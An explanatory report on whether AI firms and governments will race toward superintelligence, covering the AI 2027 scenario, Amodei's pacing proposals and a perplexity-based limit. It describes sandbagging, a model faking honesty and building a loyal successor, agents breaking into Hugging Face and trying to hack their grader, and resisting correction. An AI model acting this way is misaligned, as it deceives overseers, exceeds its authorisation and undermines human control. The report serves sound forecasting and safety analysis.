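# Will AI companies and governments race to build superintelligence despite knowing the risks?

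## What is being forecast and who decides

Several companies, most of them in the United States, are trying to build superintelligence, AI that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some of the people closest to the work say publicly that it could end in catastrophe, and a few of them mean human extinction. The forecast is that the heads of the leading American companies, the executive branch and the intelligence agencies will continue anyway. Because the forecast is about what they will do, arguments about whether continuing is wise matter here only to the extent that they influence the people in charge.

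### What the builders are afraid of

Frontier companies are those that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Their worry depends on two ideas besides superintelligence.

One risk is misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Developers train a model on examples and reward the results they like, rather than programming its aims directly, so the model can learn to pursue something other than what they meant to reward. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to fool whatever grades them.

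The other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems more capable. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build its own next generation. Not everyone accepts that self-improvement is close, as Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

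When a misaligned model is weaker than its makers, they notice the problem and retrain it. A misaligned superintelligence might hide the problem, resist correction and outplan anyone who tried to stop it, and self-improvement could take a system from harmless to dangerous before anyone had learned to tell the difference. Amodei cites the summer 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thinks agents that were just as misaligned but more capable could have done catastrophic damage. Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, reports a stronger warning in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said in September that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed him. Martin adds that people lose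 the ability to impose their will on models more capable than themselves "by definition". But greater capability doesn't by itself rule out control, since shareholders direct managers who understand the business far better than they do. The danger also requires that the system's aims differ from ours and that nobody can reliably check whether they do.

Amodei also lists dangers that don't depend on AI being misaligned, such as people using it for cyberattacks or bioterrorism. These matter here mostly because they give a government other reasons to step in.

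### The word in official documents

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence", or SI, the federal government's term for AI in general. The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order uses the definition of artificial intelligence already in US law, which covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. That definition would seem to include spam filters. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order exempts old rules, contracts and grants, and gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

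So an official reference to American leadership in Super Intelligence may have nothing to do with machines that outthink people. The week before the order, Trump said at the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", meaning the whole industry. He had just explained that he preferred the word because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the next day to ban superintelligence, by which they meant AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. No such AI exists yet. Federal agencies are also inconsistent, and Giella found both terms on the same State Department page. From here on, this report uses "superintelligence" only in the narrow sense.

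### Who can stop what

Company heads and their boards have the most direct power. Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic, Sundar Pichai at Google or Elon Musk at xAI can hold back a model or end a training run without government approval, and a board can overrule or replace a chief executive who refuses to do so. But none of them can stop a competitor, and Martin says the companies are unwilling to slow down without some assurance that rivals would not exploit the delay. An agreement among them would provide that assurance, but Amodei points out that some useful coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. Competition law is meant to keep rivals from jointly restricting what they produce.

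The president can direct federal agencies, negotiate with foreign governments, and sign or veto bills. His executive orders bind the agencies, but to bind a private company he needs a power that a statute already gives him, such as over exports, federal purchasing or national emergencies, and courts can review how he uses it. In his June order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" but concedes that advanced AI raises new national security considerations. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance favors working with AI companies over regulating them.

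The advisers who matter most now sit on the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on October 4 and that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), lists among its other members the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, adds the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and the former AI czar David Sacks, and says the group must report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibility. The report is therefore due around the start of February 2027. The task force's powers are unknown; Trump had not specified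 them as of the day after the announcement, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

Defense and intelligence agencies can refuse to buy a system or keep it off their own networks, but they have little formal power over a private company's training runs. They have more influence through what they tell the president, especially about how far ahead the United States is and whether it would catch China cheating on a deal. An agency that reports a narrow lead and poor odds of detection does much to decide the policy. Clayton oversees those assessments and, as head of the task force, now also coordinates the federal response to AI.

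Only Congress can write lasting limits that bind every American developer and carry penalties. A law needs majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. One far-reaching proposal, the Sanders–Casar bill, would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Congress could also pass a much narrower law, or none.

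China's leadership can restrain only Chinese developers, just as the American government can restrain only American ones. China matters to the forecast partly because its choices could affect whether the US pauses. Casar said that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. They fear a decisive advantage, a lead in AI large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. An agreement would need verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are complying. During President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for a deal with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

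### Three claims inside one forecast

The forecast combines three claims: superintelligence is within reach, the people in charge know it could be catastrophic, and they proceed anyway. Any one of these can be false even if the other two are true.

If AI progress levels off well short of superintelligence, companies might still spend years cutting safety work to beat each other, despite being aware of the warnings. That would not be a race to superintelligence in any sense that should frighten people.

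Knowledge is harder to establish, because people can hear a warning without believing it. The company heads have certainly heard the warnings. In a leaked prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as reported by Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A prospectus lists dangers partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so Amodei's essay, in which he asks his own industry to slow down, is better evidence of belief. The president's views are harder to determine. At the United Nations he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, but on December 4, Giella reports, he said of the technology that "sometimes it might be too super" and called for a little care. Someone who races believing the danger is modest could cause just as bad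 an outcome as someone who races expecting disaster, but would not be doing so "despite knowing the risks".

The last claim fails if those in charge believe the warnings, think superintelligence is close, and hold back.

The probability of the whole forecast is the product of three probabilities: that superintelligence is within reach, that the leaders know the danger if it is, and that they proceed if both are true. With made-up values of 80, 90 and 70 percent, the product is about 50 percent, well below any of the three. The second and third probabilities have to be conditional because the claims influence one another. Visible progress towards superintelligence would make the warnings more believable and make winning look more valuable.

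### Six levels of restraint

Racing here means developing more capable AI at a speed set by rivals, with less safety work than the developer would choose if it had no rivals. The concept is useful but hard to measure, because no outsider can observe what Google would have done without OpenAI. Restraint is easier to observe, so the scale below uses it, running from no restraint to a complete halt.

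| Level | Restraint | An example that would count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Each frontier company trains and releases its next model as soon as it can |
| 1 | One company delays alone | Anthropic holds back a finished model for six months of safety work while its rivals carry on |
| 2 | Companies agree limits | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI adopt a common cap on how fast their models may improve |
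| 3 | Binding US limits on development | Congress forbids training models above a set capability without a license |
| 4 | A US–China agreement with checks | Both countries cap large training runs and admit inspectors to data centers |
| 5 | A halt to superintelligence development | The United States, China and any other country able to build it ban the work and enforce the ban |

A higher number means that the restraint binds more parties or forbids more. It does not guarantee slower progress, because a strict agreement among companies could slow development more than a lax statute. The levels also don't have to come in order, since Congress could act before the companies reach an agreement.

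Amodei's proposal shows where some of the boundaries between levels lie. He wants pacing, which slows improvement in the best models without stopping development, whereas a pause temporarily stops the training of more capable models. His plan starts with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company. Anthropic has committed to admitting them whatever its rivals do. This makes a later promise to slow down easier to check but doesn't delay any model, so it falls short of level 1. His next step, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, would be level 2. His last step, coordination with authoritarian governments, becomes level 4 if China joins and the parties can verify compliance.

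Some announcements sound like restraint but score zero. Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could make confident safety decisions, but this would not in itself delay any model. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) observed that the accord six companies signed at the White House on September 29 is voluntary and mentions no consequences for breaking it. The accord also does not limit what anyone may build. The Sanders–Casar bill would reach level 3 if Congress enacted it. Its ban on superintelligence would reach level 5 only once other countries had also stopped, which is why the bill tells the new department to seek international agreements.

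### Making the forecast scoreable

The question "Will they race?" is too vague to settle a disagreement. If by the end of 2027 one company had held back a model for four months, the others had carried on, and Congress had passed nothing, a forecaster who predicted a race would claim to be right, and so would one who predicted that safety concerns would slow the companies down. If the question were whether restraint will have reached level 3 or higher by December 31, 2027, both would know what would prove them wrong.

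The date matters as much as the level. Binding limits are more likely to be in place by 2035 than by 2027, but they count as restraint here only if they arrive before anyone builds superintelligence. Slowing down also counts only if it is a choice, so a company that slows because it cannot get enough chips does not qualify.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some other event happens first. The event of most interest here is a warning shot, an accident or discovery that shows the danger plainly but leaves time to act. Suppose, for illustration, that binding limits have a 40 percent chance after a warning shot and 5 percent without one, and that a warning shot has a 30 percent chance of happening by the chosen date. The overall chance of limits is then 0.3 × 0.4 plus 0.7 × 0.05, or 15.5 percent, well below the 40 percent that applies only if a warning shot happens.

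A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases. If governments had stopped two of twenty dangerous technologies before a disaster, the base rate would be 10 percent, and a forecaster would start there and adjust. Forecasters disagree about which past cases are comparable enough to count.

The main events of 2026 so far:

- **June:** Trump signs an order on advanced AI that rejects heavy regulation.
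- **Summer:** OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face.
- **September 12–13:** Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI call for a slowdown.
- **September 23:** Sanders and Casar unveil their bill to ban superintelligence.
- **September 29:** Trump renames AI on the day six companies sign his accord.
- **October 4:** Trump picks his intelligence director to lead the AI task force.

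## The view that they will race

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for expecting a race, in the form of a story. It describes month by month how an American company might reach superintelligence by the end of 2027, and what the company's leaders and the White House would do if they found signs that the AI was working against them. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher whose team now works as a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. Vice President Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so at least one senior official has seen a version of the decision described in advance.

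### The vote in October 2027

The leading company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain. By September 2027 its newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies are running at about fifty times human speed. OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress in its training methods every week. DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, is two months behind.

Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain trained it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and could reward honesty only where someone could check it, so the model learned to look honest. The researchers can't see this directly, but they find that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment research, as though it had been putting effort into doing that work badly. Probes, which read a model's internal activity, also keep picking up thoughts about deception and AI takeover. But probes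 give false alarms, and a model that does alignment research has to think about deception. The safety team asks to shelve Agent-4 and go back to its weaker predecessor. OpenBrain's leaders are still hesitating when a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*.

After the leak, the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, who must decide whether to stop. The researchers who brief the committee fear that Agent-4 will take over, while OpenBrain's leaders fear DeepCent. The White House believes that it will "catastrophically lose to China" if it stops, though it has also begun to fear OpenBrain. Defense officials have been asking whether a rival's six-month lead in AI could leave a country defenseless against cyberattack. The intelligence agencies have considered the possibility of a rogue AI,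 but they mainly worry that it would ally with a foreign adversary. Many in Congress and much of the public want development stopped, but they have no vote on the committee.

The executives and officials who have votes would also lose power by slowing down, because their influence depends on OpenBrain's lead. The case for continuing has some merit, since the evidence is inconclusive and the only ways to slow down without losing the lead are to attack the Chinese project or negotiate a last-minute treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes continuing at almost full speed with more safety training and better monitoring. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

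A two-month lead makes the choice much harder. In a July 2026 interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that learning to align a superintelligence would take more than three months and probably more than a year. If he is right, OpenBrain could spend its entire lead on safety and still not finish.

In the race ending, a few quick fixes make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. China, three months behind and frightened by its own researchers' evidence of misalignment, offers large concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the president there is no reason to stop while they are winning, and he agrees. Officials and generals come to depend on Agent-5, and the two countries build robot factories and weapons at the urging of their AIs. In 2029 the countries sign a peace deal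 that the American and Chinese AIs have designed to benefit themselves. In mid-2030 the joint AI that results from the deal kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In the other ending, two committee members change their votes and the committee decides 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts off Agent-4 and builds a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. The president then uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defense, to close five trailing American AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Talks with China produce nothing. By February 2028 OpenBrain has a model that beats the top human experts at nearly every intellectual task. Even in this hopeful ending, the people in charge pause for a few months and then build superintelligence. The ending rates little more than level 1 on the scale of restraint, because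 the government closes OpenBrain's rivals to speed OpenBrain up.

### What the authors claim for it

The authors started from the present and wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next. They threw the draft away and started again several times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. They first finished the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them, and then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control. *AI 2027* presents its scenario as "one of many possible futures" and recommends neither ending, though the authors think slowing down is the better choice for the committee.

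When they published *AI 2027*, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for superintelligence to arrive, but they did not claim that it would arrive then. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were somewhat later. Their estimates then moved later still, which eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described as backpedaling. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained of substantial errors in press coverage of the change. By April the estimates were moving earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

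In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they had never been clear about whether their dates allowed for a government slowing AI development. Their dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they aren't evidence that nobody will slow down.

### Washington takes over, in secret

In *AI 2027*, the government joins the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had argued in 2024 that the government would go further and take charge. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*, he called it "an insane proposition" that Washington would let a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence. He argued that as models improve, officials will come to see AI as a decisive military technology. He expected a frightening demonstration, or the discovery of Chinese spies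 inside the AI companies, to convince them to act, and the government to be running a superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the companies might "voluntarily" merge and work for the Pentagon, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, rather than be nationalized outright.

Aschenbrenner favors a government takeover of AI development because he thinks that private companies can't keep Chinese spies out, that no chief executive should command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and that competing companies may simply race through the most dangerous period. He imagines a project leader deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months after ambiguous safety tests, when, according to intelligence reports, China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He doesn't say what the leader would choose. A single Western project could use some of its lead to work on safety,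 which separate companies could do only by coordinating, so the takeover would make caution easier as well as more urgent. But he wants that lead in order to beat the authoritarian powers, and a leader given that goal will find it hard to give up much of it.

He insists that his main claim is descriptive, and he bases it on two precedents. The government all but ignored the atomic bomb after Einstein's letter of 1939, giving the physicist Enrico Fermi just $6,000 at first, and then began a full-scale effort in December 1941. It also all but ignored Covid in early 2020, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. Both cases support his claim that Washington reacts late and then massively, but the Covid response doesn't support a race. Governments closed much of the economy because they were afraid of the virus, which is closer to a halt than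 to a Manhattan Project.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of Leopold Aschenbrenner's eight major predictions as on track, two as open and two as too early to grade. The clear miss is his forecast that open-source models would fade. That miss matters to the argument because a government project that guards its models gains less if anyone can download something nearly as good. The US government has put its intelligence director in charge of a task force and signed a voluntary accord with six companies. This is well short of a merger, but his deadline is still more than a year away.

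Aschenbrenner wanted the project locked down, with researchers vetted, monitored and working in a secure facility. Kokotajlo and his coauthors consider that secrecy dangerous because it limits how many people can weigh the risk. In their 2025 scenario, OpenBrain cites the danger of its models as a reason not to tell the public about them. Apart from Chinese spies, only the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, and a few dozen officials know about Agent-2, an earlier model. OpenBrain then uses security clearances to push out employees who sympathize with AI safety, for fear that they will talk. When the crucial evidence arrives, only about ten alignment researchers are inside the project, and the committee votes only because someone leaks a memo. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who multiply its expertise by five, reduce groupthink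 and help expose Agent-4's lies.

The argument holds even if no one involved is wicked. If only ten people can judge the evidence, and most of their colleagues have already staked their careers on the answer, a mistake is likely to go uncorrected. Secrecy could in principle help the cautious, because a government that controls a single secret project can stop it without seeking approval from Congress or worrying about the markets. But the government would have to want to stop, and the few people best placed to persuade it would be easy to remove.

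### Amodei's trap

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo write as outsiders, but the chief executive of Anthropic has made a similar argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) defined "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it might be only one or two years away. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI could bring in trillions of dollars a year, and he described a trap in which AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilization will find it very difficult to impose any restraints on it at all.

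He also thought that stopping, or even slowing down substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", because the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that somebody will follow it. If the democracies agreed to stop, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to enforce a deal with them. The prize makes people want to continue, and without enforcement, even those who would rather stop might continue. Of these two causes, engineers and diplomats can fix only the lack of enforcement.

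Amodei favored limited rules at first, but thought there was a decent chance that stronger evidence of imminent danger would eventually justify much stronger action. By June he wanted the government to require tests for several dangers, including loss of control and automated AI research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. By September he was asking the whole industry to slow down. This shows that a man who described restraint as nearly impossible could be campaigning for it eight months later, though it doesn't refute the trap, because he may not get the restraint he asked for. The belief that nobody can stop is also partly self-fulfilling, because it gives a chief executive who holds it a good reason to keep going.

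### What drives the race

The three accounts put different people in charge, but between them they rely on six drivers:

- A rival is close behind, so any delay could hand over the lead. Companies feel this about each other as well as about China.
- The winner stands to make an enormous amount of money, and so does everyone who has invested in the winner.
- Slowing down would cost the people who make the decision some of their power.
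- The evidence of danger is ambiguous until late, which gives anyone who wants to continue a respectable reason.
- Secrecy leaves the judgment to a small group, most of whom have a stake in the answer.
- Each contender believes that it is the safest one to win. The authors of the scenario point to an old email in which OpenAI's cofounder Ilya Sutskever wrote that the company was founded partly to avoid an AI dictatorship, which its founders feared that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind might create.

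The six reasons are connected. Secrecy makes the evidence harder to assess, and money and power both give people a motive to find it reassuring. Leaders can also use a rival to justify continuing whether it is close or falling behind. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain can't stop in October 2027 because DeepCent is too close, and in November it won't stop because it is winning, although the gap has grown by only a month. If leaders reason like that, a bigger American lead won't make them more cautious. Verification would address their fear of being overtaken, but not their wish to win.

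### The scenario's 2026 and the real one

Much of the scenario has held up well. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress in 2025 at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and by August the project had raised that figure to between 70 and 90 percent. The project was grading its own predictions, but others came to similar conclusions. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had expected slower progress partly because they thought governments would intervene, wrote a year later that many of the predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* counts 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track.

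Most of those predictions concern technology and business. The record on how companies and governments behave is more mixed. The authors correctly expected the leading companies to spend early 2026 automating their own programming, and OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 slightly exceeded their forecast. They also expected one company to lead its American rivals by three to nine months, but found a lead of zero to two months. The smaller lead makes slowing down harder than in the story, where a single committee could slow the most advanced American AI development. A company that slowed alone in 2026 would lose its place within weeks.

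The scenario's largest error about governments concerned China. In its mid-2026 chapter, Beijing nationalizes AI research and moves its chips to one enormous site. The authors conceded in August that this had apparently not happened. Their guess that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the four months they measured. If China isn't mobilizing, the strongest excuse for an American race is weaker than they expected, but that won't do much to prevent one if American officials believe China is mobilizing anyway.

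The US government has acted on AI sooner than it does in the story. The fictional Pentagon expands its work with OpenBrain in late 2026, and according to the tracker, the real Defense Department's dealings with AI companies are ahead of that schedule. AI is only fifth on the fictional administration's list of priorities until February 2027, and the fictional president takes no public action on it in 2026. The real president issued orders in June and September of that year and created a task force in October. The fictional Congress issues subpoenas after the leak in October 2027. A real Senate subcommittee had already heard testimony from Kokotajlo on September 30, 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. *Introducing AI 2027* notes that Kokotajlo made a similar error in 2021, when he forecast that American limits on chip exports to China would come in mid-2024. They came in late 2022. Acting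 early does not necessarily mean acting cautiously, though, since export limits are a way to win a race.

The story's mistake about the companies bears most directly on the forecast. In the story, only the trailing companies ask for rules to slow development, in July 2027, and the president is too committed to OpenBrain to listen. In reality, the heads of four leading companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. Two months earlier, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The evidence of danger was also more public than in the story, where Agent-4 never leaves its data center and the world learns about it from a leaked memo. The break-in at Hugging Face was reported publicly.

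People in the industry have worried more openly than the scenario predicted. That should lower confidence in its race ending, which depends heavily on secrecy and unanimity among leaders. I would lower it only a little, because appeals still count as level 0 until somebody delays a model.

### A story is not a probability

Gary Marcus, a neuroscientist at New York University, has dismissed Kokotajlo's darker scenarios as speculative fiction, eWeek reports. Arithmetic supports his objection, since a story in which ten things must happen in turn, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, has about an 11 percent chance of coming true. *AI 2027* has many more than ten steps. Readers tend to overestimate the chances of such a story because each convincing detail makes the whole feel more likely.

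But leaders could race without a stolen model, a leaked memo or a committee of ten. The chance of a race is the sum over every path that leads to one, so it could be high or low even if this path is very unlikely. The two endings share all their premises up to the vote, and those premises don't determine how it goes. The authors found the race ending more plausible, which is evidence of what some well-informed people think. The tabletop exercises add a little evidence, since the players made their own choices, but nobody in a game has a real company or country to lose.

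The authors have since put the chance of Plan A, their 2026 proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. That is roughly an estimate for level 4. The remaining 80 to 95 percent includes futures in which companies agree on limits, Congress imposes them, or AI progress stalls before anyone has to choose, so it is not their probability of a race.

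## The view that they will slow down together

If the companies and governments leading the race all believe that building superintelligence is dangerous, they have a reason to agree to slow down. The heads of several leading companies argued for this in the autumn of 2026, and the AI Futures Project had already published a plan for the American and Chinese governments to do it. People who discuss these proposals often fail to distinguish the claim that a slowdown is likely, which is a forecast, from the claims that it is desirable or feasible.

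### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei wrote that he wanted the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later examined Anthropic and found that its models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

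In the break-in, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet by hijacking huge numbers of computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic had had milder incidents too, and he asked every frontier company to act as if the break-in had happened to it.

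He also said he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023, when others first called for one, because the models of that time could not deceive or plan well enough to be worth studying for those dangers. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

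The three steps of his plan are embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China. They need not happen strictly in order. The evaluators, from organizations such as METR, would work inside the companies, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. They would check both the finished models and how the company trains them, and would report incidents. The other two steps depend on this access, because no company will keep to a limit for long if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

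### Who said yes

OpenAI had been moving in the same direction. In October 2025 it aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. By June 2026, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected only that AI might do a significant fraction of its research by that date, alongside people (The Decoder, *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*). They also called for an international body that could slow frontier development. A few days before Amodei's essay, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

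Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all said yes to Amodei within hours, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers depend on, disagreed, and the US government then called the idea a hoax. Huang doesn't run a frontier company, so the others could still agree without him. The government's refusal is more serious, because Amodei's second step needs its help.

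It is less clear what the four executives agreed to. Supporting a slower pace in general does not commit a company to a particular limit, and Amodei had not yet proposed one.

### Five principles for a law

He became more specific on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier, built on five principles:

- **Risk assessments.** A company must assess a frontier model's risks whenever it starts training the model or using it internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
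- **Testing.** Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company must admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company must wait before using it to help build the next one.
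- **Pacing.** A company can't train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless its safety and security have improved to match.

A law like this would reach level 3 on the scale of restraint. Amodei wants it to set a minimum that individual states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. He also says that nobody should trust the industry to regulate itself, because a single company that defects could endanger the public. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, though one academic he interviewed expects Trump to veto whatever they pass.

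The newest idea is a waiting period, which Amodei compares to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. He recommends 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment. During the wait, the company can still use the new model for safety and security work.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the rule in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress accelerates. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. These results depend on the AI Futures Project's assumptions, but both delays are well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Most of that time would have to come from his fifth principle, and he has not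 said where its thresholds should be.

China creates another gap. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so if they slowed down by two years and China did not, they would lose the lead he wants to keep. He proposes holding China back at the same time by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centers, protecting trade secrets, and cracking down on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. This might work, but his plan for slowing down would then include an effort to win, and the Chinese government may be less willing to take part in the third step if it notices.

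### A limit measured by perplexity

On the same day that Amodei proposed his law, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that people should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans. They would rather never build it than give up human control. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they don't consider alignment enough, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding.

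The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If the frontier companies adopted such limits, that would be level 2.

A shared limit needs a shared measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has never seen and, at each point, gives a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. Call the probabilities it gave to the pieces that did come next p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. Then

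loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n, and perplexity = e^loss.

If a model gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two correct pieces, its perplexity is 4, meaning that on average it is as unsure as someone guessing among four equally likely options. Lower scores are better.

Pachocki had proposed the measure the week before and published OpenAI's scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) points out that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Perplexity also doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right test questions.

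But developers measure perplexity after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, when it practices tasks and gets rewards for succeeding. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own curve, but he saw three problems with using the measure as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 sets them out in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

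One problem with a cap on perplexity is that perplexity misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a cap would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved enormously. A cap just below GPT-5.2's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

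Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a company could stay under the limit by changing how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. Mowshowitz adds that even honest companies would have trouble comparing their scores, because they divide text into pieces differently and train on different data.

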